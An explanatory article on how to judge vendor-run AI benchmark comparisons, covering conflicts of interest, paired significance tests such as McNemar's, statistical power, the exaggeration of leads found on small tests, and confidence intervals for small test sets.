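# Statistical power and conflicts of interest in AI comparisons run by vendors

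## What a vendor-run comparison claims

In a vendor-run comparison, a company that sells or releases an AI system gives its own system and one or more rivals the same questions, scores the answers and publishes the result. The result is usually a table in a launch announcement, with a column for each system and a row for each test. Such a test is commonly called a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as test data and a metric that researchers share to compare models on some task. A metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number.

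*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) argues that developers' model announcements now define the state of the art, for both researchers and the public, more than peer-reviewed papers do. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek examined the announcements of 139 models that eleven prominent developers released in 2025 and found 231 different benchmarks in them. The EU's AI Act also relies on benchmarks to determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, as Eriksson and colleagues point out. Most buyers have little other evidence, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes scores as stand-ins for capabilities that customers cannot assess directly.

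Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives a historical explanation for why test scores carry so much weight. In an essay on the institute's website, he reduces machine learning to one trick: split the data into a training part and a test part, let people do whatever they like with the training part, and rank their models on the test part. Competition over those rankings has been the main way the field advances. Statistical theory prescribed locking the test data away, but practitioners put it on the internet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though they should not have.

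### One comparison from start to finish

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an evaluation into three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the systems, and analysing and reporting the results. In a hypothetical example, the vendor of system A wants to show that A answers customer-support questions better than a rival, B.

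A's vendor begins by choosing 200 items. An item is one question or task, along with whatever a scorer needs to mark it, usually a reference answer. The choice can introduce two kinds of error. One is chance, because another 200 items from the same source would have given somewhat different scores. The other is bias, because the items may suit A. If the vendor takes them from the same customer logs that its engineers have used for a year to improve A, the set will favour A, even if nobody intended it.

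Next the vendor runs both systems. B, the rival system, is the comparator. Each system runs inside a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools, budgets and retry rules that surround it during the test. The main danger at this step is unequal treatment, because A's vendor knows how to get good answers out of A and may know much less about B. Some vendors don't run B at all and copy its score from an older announcement. Readers often cannot detect either problem. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that vendors publish coding results with very little information about the harness or the prompts. Scores also depend partly on luck, because many systems answer the same question differently when asked twice.

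A program can then grade the answers by comparing them with reference answers, or the vendor can use human graders or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades other systems' output. A wrong reference answer penalises any system that got the question right, and an LLM judge that scores long answers higher gives an advantage to systems that write them.

The vendor now averages. A has 170 right out of 200, or 85%, and B has 160, or 80%. The difference between the scores, 5 percentage points, is the gap. Behind the two averages lies this pattern:

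| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The two systems were both right or both wrong on 170 of the items. The whole gap comes from the other 30, the discordant items, of which A won 20 and B won 10. The averages do not show this split. The scores would also be 85% and 80% if A had correctly answered everything B did plus ten more questions, or if the systems had disagreed on 70 items and A had won 40 of them. A vendor that publishes only the averages leaves out what a reader needs to judge how much luck contributed to the result.

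An average score can also hide which tasks each model does better. Lawrence Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) gives the example of Google's PaLM, which scored 69.6% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, against 65% for an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. PaLM was ahead in most categories, but the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics, which mattered more to many users than the overall score.

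Finally, the vendor chooses which results to include in the table. If it ran eight tests and shows only the five it won, the table is misleading even though every number in it is true.

### Three claims in one table

A reader who sees 85% for system A next to 80% for system B may conclude that A scored higher on these items, that A would score higher on similar items, or that A is better for the reader's own purpose. These claims need different evidence, but launch announcements tend not to distinguish them.

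The claim that A scored higher on these 200 items describes a past result, so the choice of items cannot make it false. A harness that favors one system or faulty marking can make it worthless, though, because the scores then don't show how the two systems did on equal terms. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the uncertainty about the wider universe includes the luck of which questions made it into the test.

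Generalized accuracy is what most people want to know about. In symbols, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if a system gets item *i* right and 0 if it does not. The score on *n* items is

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

and the target is the average of *s* over the whole population from which the items came. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out conditions that together license the step from the score to the target. The test items must be independent of the system, so that nobody has trained it on them. They must be independent draws from one and the same population. And there must be enough of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that weaker versions of these conditions will sometimes do. A's vendor can meet the last condition by spending money. Whether it has met the others depends on how it came by its 200 questions, and a table of scores contains no information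 about that.

A could score higher than B and still be worse for the reader's purpose. Suppose that A's 30 wrong answers are confident inventions, while most of B's 40 are "I don't know". A company might well prefer B for its support desk, but the score counts both kinds of failure alike. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that a rule for basing decisions on scores reflect what the user values, be fair across subgroups and have no harmful wider effects. Adding test questions cannot show whether a rule meets these requirements.

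Sanmi Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. A team checking whether its latest version is an improvement can use one as a compass, which only has to point in roughly the right direction. A benchmark used as a certificate has to justify trust in an absolute level of performance. Koyejo cites interviews in which practitioners of every sort used benchmarks to compare models, while those working in products and policy often judged the same benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. Chan advises buyers to test a system on the tasks they want it for.

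A's vendor can safely say that A answered 170 of the vendor's 200 questions correctly and B answered 160, if it ran and marked both systems fairly. To say that A is more accurate than B on support questions, it also needs to make the case that the 200 questions are a fair sample and that A's 20 to 10 lead on the questions only one system answered correctly is more than luck would readily produce. The table doesn't support the claim that A is the better choice for a buyer's support desk.

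### Chance error, bias and the order of the systems

The errors along the way fall into two kinds, and they respond very differently to a bigger test:

measured gap = real gap + bias + chance error

Chance error comes from which questions happen to be selected and from variability in the systems' answers. It raises the measured gap in some tests and lowers it in others, and its typical size halves with four times as many independent questions. Bias shifts the gap in the same direction every time. If the choice of questions favors A by 4 points in a test of 200, it will also do so in a test of 20,000 chosen in the same way, and the larger test will only estimate the biased gap more precisely.

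The best-known demonstration comes from ImageNet, a test of image recognition with 1,000 classes and roughly 100 test images for each, more than enough to make chance error small. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested well-known models on them. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled. The ranking of the models, however, stayed almost the same.

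Hardt (2026) builds on this second result in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, arguing that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings, rather than measurements of how good any one model is. For example, if a set of images is too easy by the same amount for every model, the error raises every score equally and leaves the differences between scores, and so the ranking, unchanged. Salaudeen and Hardt took the idea much further in *ImageNot* (2024). They assembled a dataset from noisy web data that was similar to ImageNet in size but as different as possible in other ways, trained the important model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and got the same ranking.

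That is encouraging for anyone who wants to know which of two systems is better, but it helps A's vendor less than it seems to. One reason is that a vendor advertising "5 points better" is making a claim about the size of the gap, which can change even when the order stays the same. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the gains of some models over others shrank when experts relabelled ImageNet pictures to allow several correct labels per picture.

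Hardt doubts that the old stability of model rankings carries over to language models. Developers train these models on huge collections of web text, so outsiders do not know how much each one has trained for the test task, and a worse model may score higher because it had more of that training. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, which vendors do not do for their launch tables. Rankings based on averages over many different tasks are also fragile, because adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models.

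Subtracting one system's score from another's cancels only the errors that all the systems share, and this is where a vendor-run test differs most from ImageNet. An item set built from A's own customer logs, or a harness that suits A, helps only A, so the full advantage remains in the gap between the scores.

### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome that could influence how someone designs, runs or reports a test, even if it doesn't. Being on the vendor's payroll or under contract to it is enough to establish a conflict, but bias in the result has to be shown separately. Chan criticizes launch announcements but acknowledges that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, because it is difficult to know how well a rival's model performs.

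A company's conflict of interest is plainest when it sells one of the systems in its comparison table, but it can also have a stake when none of its products appear there. *IBIB* (2026), a test of AI services for businesses, ranks eleven systems, including several from competitors of its sponsor, Iterate.ai. All the authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. They disclose this and add that they tested no Iterate product, paid the full $245.99 for running the models, and took no free credits from any vendor. These details help readers weigh the company's interest.

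The usual labels for independence can obscure a vendor's interest in the result. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party evaluation, which a vendor does in-house, from second-party evaluation by a contractor and third-party evaluation by independent outsiders. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 248 sources that reported evaluations after a model's release, and found 20 in which a vendor scored both its own model and other companies' models. They labelled the vendor's scores for its own model first-party and its scores for the other models third-party. This is consistent, since someone other than those models' vendors tested them, but the tester was a competitor, so "third-party" in this sense doesn't guarantee that the tester was disinterested.

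A vendor also has a conflict of interest when it funds the test. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This does not prove that the o3 score was inflated, but outsiders had to take it on trust that the model and the test items were independent. Any claim about the model's performance beyond those items depends on that independence.

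People who work in industry also help write the tests. In the announcements that Baack and colleagues studied, 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, the industry share was 64.5%. Most of these authors were presumably not trying to help a particular product, but a company that writes the test decides what counts as being good at the task.

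Graders can also have a stake in the result if the vendor pays them and they know whose answers they are marking. So can outside testing firms, which have a reason to be lenient if they hope for another contract. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when the companies they test pay them or buy other services from them.

The effect of these interests on scores has to be measured, and the result can be unexpected. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether language models understand the rules for software version numbers, used items proposed by models from several vendors. It compared each model's score on the 60 items from its own vendor's family with its score on the 120 from the others. No model had a statistically significant advantage on its own family's items, and Gemini did significantly worse on them, 70.0% against 83.9%. But the check was small.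 GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own family's items, and with so few items, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so a real advantage of that size could easily have gone undetected.

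## How large a gap a test of a given size can detect

A's 5-point lead over B means little unless we know how much it would vary across random samples of 200 questions. Statisticians worked out how to calculate this long ago, but reports on language models mostly ignored it. Much current practice comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a test's questions as a random sample from a larger population. Miller, who works at Anthropic, itself a vendor, complains that the industry prints the highest number in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

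### The standard error of one score

Suppose that a system would get a share *p* of all possible support questions right. On a randomly chosen question it scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its score therefore misses the average by 1 − *p* in a share *p* of cases, and by *p* in the rest. The average squared miss is the variance:

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and *p*:

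standard error of a score = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Since *p* is unknown, we estimate it with the measured score. The standard error is then √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or 2.5 percentage points, for A and 2.8 points for B. A measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so A's 85% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80% to 90%.

### The standard error of a gap

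If A and B had answered two separate samples of questions, their chance errors would be independent and the variances would add:

unpaired standard error = √(2.5² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.8 points

A reader has to use this formula when a vendor has copied a rival's score from an announcement that used a different sample of questions. When both systems answered the same questions, the formula overstates the smallest gap the test can detect, because the effect of drawing hard or easy questions largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

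A paired comparison exploits this by working with the difference on each question. That difference is +1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right, and 0 where they are both right or both wrong. Its square is 1 on every discordant item and 0 elsewhere, so the average square equals the share of discordant items, *d*. Subtracting the square of the average difference, which is the gap *g*, leaves the variance:

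paired standard error = √((*d* − *g*²)/*n*)

A and B disagreed on 30 of the 200 items, so *d* is 0.15. The gap *g* is 0.05. The standard error is √((0.15 − 0.0025)/200), or 2.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 5 ± 1.96 × 2.7 points, or about −0.3 to 10.3 points.

The unpaired formula gives the same answer as the paired one when the two systems' successes are unrelated. At 85% and 80% accuracy, unrelated systems would disagree on about 58 of 200 items. Real systems disagree on far fewer because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. In the median case, the unpaired analysis needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired sample-size formula to Miller,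 but Miller's formula assumes a paired analysis.

Vendors rarely publish the number of discordant items, but it is fairly predictable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the paired variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests it was close to *p*(1 − *p*) for pairs with similar accuracy, which makes the standard error of the gap about equal to that of a single score. This rule implies that two models near 80% accuracy disagree on about 16% of items and two models near 50% on about 25%, so A and B are a typical pair. Models disagree more than the rule predicts on multiple-choice tests where they do little better than guessing, but the rule is still a useful check for readers who have only two averages and the number of questions.

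### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published a test for this kind of data in 1947. It ignores the 170 items on which A and B had the same result, because those contain no information about which system is better. If the two were equally accurate across the whole population of questions, each of the 30 items on which they differed would be as likely to favour B as A, and A's 20 wins would be like 20 heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin.

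The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 10, in either direction, is 0.099. This is the exact *p*-value. By convention a result counts as statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05, and this one is not. A quicker version divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

(20 − 10)/√30 = 1.83

For significance the ratio has to reach 1.96. A value of 1.83 corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.068.

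The two versions differ because the exact test is conservative. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated how often each version finds a difference when there is none. For the exact test, this false alarm rate was just over 3% even with 100 pairs, although the nominal rate is 5%. The paper recommends a compromise, the mid-*p* test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 situations examined. For A and B it gives a *p*-value of 0.071, so switching versions does not make the difference between them significant at the 5% level.

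The result is close to significant, though. If one of B's 10 wins had gone to A, the split would have been 21 to 9 and the exact *p*-value 0.043. The data fit a lead of 10 points about as well as they fit no lead, so A's vendor has not established which is true, and it would be wrong to conclude that A and B are equally good.

The other two splits that would give the same averages lead to quite different conclusions:

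| Discordant items won by A and by B | Paired standard error | Exact *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.5 points | 0.002 |
| 20 and 10 | 2.7 points | 0.10 |
| 40 and 30 | 4.2 points | 0.28 |

### Power and the smallest detectable gap

A significance test checks whether a measured gap could easily be due to chance. Before running a comparison, it is more useful to know the test's statistical power, which is the probability that it will detect a real gap of a given size.

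Suppose that the real gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Chance error pushes the measured gap below the significance threshold about half the time, so the power is 50%. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the usual minimum, the real gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

With 200 items, 15% of them discordant, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is about 7.5 points. If A were really 5 points better, the test would give a significant result only about 45% of the time. If A were 2 points better, it would do so 11% of the time.

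Solving for *n* gives the number of items needed to detect a real gap *g* with 80% power:

*n* = 2.8² × (*d* − *g*²)/*g*²

| Real gap | 10% of items discordant | 15% discordant | 25% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 460 | 780 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 2,900 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 11,800 | 19,600 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of items needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The number needed is also roughly proportional to the discordant share. If A and B agreed no more often than unrelated systems would, detecting a 5-point gap would take about 900 items instead of 460. Two versions of the same model may disagree on very few items, in which case a modest test can tell them apart. The formula becomes unreliable when only a handful of items are discordant, which is common in tests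 for rare failures. It also assumes that the items are independent, and several questions about one document provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

These calculations are easy to get wrong by a factor of two. Kotawala describes a tempting shortcut that takes the variance of a single score and reduces it to allow for the correlation between the systems, but leaves out the chance error of the second system. For models scoring 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the test needs 1,028 items, but the shortcut gives 515.

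The gap in the formula should come from outside the test, for example from the smallest difference that would matter to a buyer or from the improvements that earlier models achieved. Using the gap the test itself measured is circular, because a lucky result inflates that gap and so makes the test look adequate.

### Asking each question more than once

When a system gives varying answers to the same question, part of the chance error comes from the answers rather than from the choice of questions. Miller's version of the formula separates the two:

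*n* = 2.8² × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K* + *σ*²_B/*K*)/*g*²

Here *ω*² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the systems' average scores. The two *σ*² terms are the variances of each system's repeated answers to a single question, and *K* is the number of times each system answers each question. Increasing *K* reduces the contribution of the *σ*² terms but does not change *ω*². When *K* = 1, the three variances add up to *d* − *g*².

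In Miller's worked example, where answers do not vary and *ω*² is 1/9, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. In a second example, with 198 questions and answers that do vary, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Both examples contain an arithmetic error. The stated assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the systems) give an *ω*² of 1/12, which lowers the 969 to about 730 and the 7.5 to about 6.8, but the advice to use at least 1,000 questions still holds.

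Repetition helps most when the variation in answers exceeds the variation due to the choice of questions, which Wang found is usually the case in paired comparisons. HumanEval, a widely used programming test, has only 164 problems. For typical models at about 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a measured gap of 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. The gaps detectable with 80% power are about 1.4 times as large as these significance thresholds.

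A's vendor could therefore detect a considerably smaller gap with its 200 questions by running them ten times. It would then be comparing average success rates, though, and a customer usually sees one answer. Wang also points out that with enough repetition even a tiny but consistent advantage becomes statistically significant, so someone still has to decide how large an advantage matters.

Miller advises against lowering a system's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, as an easier way to get steady answers. In a true-or-false example where the system's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, removing the randomness means it gets each question either always right or always wrong. Its answers to a given question stop varying, but the variance in scores between questions triples, leaving the total variance unchanged. Lowering the temperature may also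 alter the system's average score.

### How published comparisons measure up

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) introduced many language researchers to power analysis in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, four years before Miller. They examined GLUE, then a standard set of language-understanding tests, and compared the smallest gap each test could detect with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record. WNLI, with 147 items, could detect a gap of about 5.3 points, while the average claimed improvement was 1.7. For MRPC, with 1,725 items, the figures were 1.6 and 0.6. The largest test, with 390,965 items, could detect a tenth of a point, well below the improvements claimed on it. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons had adequate power.

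The 46% is approximate because most papers reported neither a significance test nor how often the models agreed, so the agreement had to be estimated. Tests with human raters came out worse. In a sample of papers from a 2019 conference, 69% of such experiments used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design, 100 items with three raters each, could reliably detect only large differences.

Tests have since grown, but the leading models have also moved closer together. Kotawala checked the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours were smaller than 2.8 standard errors, too small for the test to detect with 80% power. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) audited 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model beats the next one down, and found that 391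 lacked statistical support. The leaderboard ranks hundreds of models within a limited range of scores, so there are bound to be tiny gaps between neighbours. A vendor comparing its new model with one or two rivals may well have a larger gap to detect.

Kotawala's standard is also stricter than statistical significance. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The approximate version of McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.049 and the exact version 0.054. Either way, reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about twice as many questions.

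Power analysis has reached practical manuals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) tells engineers to do one before commissioning an evaluation and teaches the method with Miller's 198-question example. Miller also gives a fictional case in which a model called Dreadnought beats its rival Galleon by about 3 points on each of two tests and loses by 2.5 points on a third. Dreadnought's wins, on 164 problems and on 250 problems translated into ten languages, are not statistically significant. Galleon's win, on 5,000 questions, is the only one not readily explained by chance, yet a buyer who counted wins would choose Dreadnought.

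### When a small test is enough

Running a large test is expensive, so several research groups have proposed micro-benchmarks, small subsets of a test chosen to predict models' scores on the whole. Some have as few as 10 items, which seems to contradict the table of required sizes. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used stored results for hundreds of models on four large tests to measure how often a subset put two models in the same order as the full test. They built subsets repeatedly, using four selection methods and random choice, and called a subset consistent for a given gap between models if it matched the full test's order at least 80% of the time.

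With 10 items, no selection method consistently ranked models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. On MMLU, 10 randomly chosen items consistently ranked models only if they were at least 20 points apart. It took about 250 items to rank models 2 points apart, and with that many, random selection did about as well as the elaborate methods. The problem is worst among similar models. In a group of 32 models of the same size, 51% of all pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and 25 items were too few to rank those pairs consistently. Even 1,000 items were too few for the 21% of pairs within 2 points.

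The 250 items for a 2-point gap are far fewer than the 2,900 in the table above because the standard of proof is weaker. Getting the order right 80% of the time requires a real gap of only 0.84 standard errors, whereas 80% power requires 2.8. The number of items grows with the square of that ratio, so the weaker standard needs about one eleventh as many. For a 2-point gap with 15% of items discordant, that is 265 items, close to what Yauney and colleagues observed.

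The weaker standard may be good enough for a development team choosing between two versions of its own model, where a wrong choice does little harm. It is a poor basis for advertising because one system nearly always scores higher on a subset, so a vendor following this standard would announce a winner even when the systems were equal.

### Why small tests exaggerate

A small test may miss a real advantage, and when it does find an advantage, the measured size is probably too large.

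Suppose that A is 2 points better than B, that 15% of items are discordant, and that a careful vendor announces only significant results. With 200 items the standard error is 2.7 points, so a lead has to reach about 5.4 points to be significant. Any lead the vendor can announce is therefore more than two and a half times the true 2 points.

| Items | Chance of a significant lead for A | Smallest significant lead | Average significant lead |
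|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11% | 5.4 points | 6.7 points |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 2,900 | 80% | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, called this a magnitude error and defined the exaggeration ratio as the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The ratio is about 3.3 in the 200-item test, compared with only 1.12 at 80% power, and it becomes a problem once power falls below about 50%. They also defined a sign error as a significant result in the wrong direction. Sign errors become common only when power falls to around 10% or less. In the 200-item test, about 3% of significant results would favour B, the worse system.

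Gelman and Carlin's main example comes from a survey of parents, which found that the most attractive ones were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl as their first child, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research on birth ratios suggests that any real difference is well under 1 point. They calculated that even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. A significant result from a small study is therefore, if anything, less impressive, contrary to a belief they single out, that it is especially impressive because the study succeeded under difficult conditions.

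Many vendors do not test for significance and announce any lead they find. This exaggerates leads less than announcing only the significant ones, but it also means the worse model is declared the winner more often. In the 200-item example, the average announced lead would be about 3 points instead of the true 2. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulated two models with true accuracies of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks, and the worse one won in 43.4% of 3,000 runs. The winner's score averaged 51.5%, more than a point above the true accuracy of the models that won. When the true gap was 10 points, almost all of this inflation disappeared.

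If outsiders repeat a small vendor-run test with many more questions, the vendor's lead will tend to shrink even if the vendor chose its questions fairly and ran both systems properly, so a shrinking lead is weak evidence of manipulation.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that Gelman and Carlin's measures help neither in designing studies nor in interpreting results, and that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds some minimum worth caring about. The exaggeration ratio is also hard to use in practice because it depends on the true gap, which a reader has to assume. The filtering effect is still real, and the proposed test doesn't favor A's vendor either. If a buyer would switch systems only for an advantage of more than 2 points, A's measured lead exceeds that minimum by 3 points, or 1.1 standard errors. A system exactly 2 points better than B would show a lead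 at least as large as A's about 13% of the time.

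## Confidence intervals and significance tests on small test sets

The interval given earlier for A's accuracy, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the individual results look like. The approximation is good for 170 right out of 200, but many tests are much smaller, partly because expert-written items are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a mathematics competition test with 15 problems, and FrontierMath, whose roughly 300 problems fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. A vendor that reports results by category also divides a large test into several small ones.

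### Where the textbook interval fails

Suppose that 7 of A's 200 questions are about refunds and A gets all 7 right. The standard error is √(1 × 0/7), which is zero, so the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%. This implies that A certainly never gets a refund question wrong, but 7 questions are too few to show that. A score of 19 out of 20 gives an interval from 85% to 105%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%.

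Both happen because the formula calculates the standard error from the measured score, as if that were the true accuracy. Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. It keeps every true accuracy *p* that is compatible with the measured score *s*, and uses the standard error that *p* itself would produce:

|*s* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval. With *z* = 1.96, they are

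(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a perfect score, the Wilson interval runs from *n*/(*n* + 3.84) to 100%. This is about 65% to 100% for 7 out of 7, and 96% to 100% for 100 out of 100. For A's 170 out of 200, the Wilson interval is 79.4% to 89.3%, close to the textbook interval of 80.1% to 89.9%.

A simple Bayesian method gives similar intervals. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates on the results. The updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong). The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution, which most statistical software can calculate. Seven right answers out of seven give an interval of 63% to 99.7%.

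The Bayesian method also produces statements that a vendor may prefer to a *p*-value. A won 20 of the 30 discordant items, so A's share of such items follows a beta distribution with parameters 21 and 11 and has a 96% probability of exceeding one half. That sounds more convincing than the exact *p*-value of 0.10, but both figures come from the same 20 to 10 split. The 96% is the probability that A is ahead by any amount, including a lead too small to matter.

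### How much the choice of method matters

Bowyer and colleagues measured the coverage of several kinds of interval, meaning how often they contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). The textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy in 92.5% of the 100-item tests, and less often in smaller tests. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test's own items to estimate how much the score varies, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%.

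Much of the shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores. If every true accuracy is equally likely, so is every possible number of right answers. The chance of getting 0 or 100 right on a 100-item test is then 2 in 101, and at those scores the textbook interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy. With 10 items the chance is 2 in 11, so coverage cannot exceed 82%. The shortfall on a real test therefore depends on how close the systems' true accuracy is to 100%. If a system's true accuracy is 98%, the textbook interval from 100 items contains that value in about 87% of tests, and the Wilson interval in 95%.

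The Bayesian method had an advantage in these simulations because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. This match guarantees correct coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the textbook ones.

For two systems tested on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried performed badly on small tests, and they recommended a Bayesian simulation. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared more methods on tests of up to 100 items. A simple adjustment by Bonett and Price had better coverage in the worst cases than the Bayesian simulation, and it ran much faster. The adjustment adds one imaginary win for each system and then applies the ordinary paired formula. With 21 wins for A and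 11 for B on 202 items, the interval for A's lead is −0.5 to 10.4 points, compared with −0.3 to 10.3 without the adjustment. Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that the bootstrap performs badly on small tests. On paired right-or-wrong data, no version of it reached 95% coverage even with 100 items.

Standard methods do better on larger tests. Wang considers the bell-curve approximation adequate above about 100 items. Kotawala simulated comparisons large enough to have 80% power in theory, and the approximate McNemar test, the mid-*p* test and the paired bootstrap each had a median power of 79%. Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook method for tests with thousands of items but don't name a cutoff, because it would depend on the test. They argue that the safer methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large tests.

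The power of a paired comparison depends on the number of discordant items, those on which the two results differ, so the total number of items is a poor guide to it. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, the median comparison on one dataset had 18 discordant items, and 20 of the 114 comparisons had fewer than 10. The study used the exact McNemar test there because a bootstrap over all the items would treat a few results in the same direction as if they were a stable average.

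### Overlapping intervals do not show a tie

Readers often compare two systems by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. A clinical study from New York University compared general-purpose models with specialized medical tools, partly on 500 questions from MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. TechTarget reported scores of 94.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 89.6% for OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors. The Wilson intervals, 91.8% to 95.9% and 86.6% to 92.0%, overlap slightly, so a reader might call the result a tie.

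The gap is 4.6 points, with an unpaired standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 8.0 points. The *p*-value is just under 0.008, and a paired test would normally make it smaller.

Checking for overlap is too strict because it adds the two standard errors, as if both scores had to be wrong by a large amount in opposite directions at once. Two 95% intervals just touch when

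gap = 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B)

but an unpaired test needs only

gap = 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two independent scores have equal standard errors, their 95% confidence intervals just touch when the scores differ by 3.92 times the standard error of one score, but a difference of 2.77 times is enough for significance at the 5% level. Intervals that just touch therefore correspond to a *p*-value of about 0.006.

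Separate intervals also contain no information about pairing. A's and B's Wilson intervals, 79% to 89% and 74% to 85%, overlap widely. They would be the same if the discordant items split 10 to 0, which gives a *p*-value of 0.002. A vendor that wants to show whether its lead could be luck should publish an interval for the gap.

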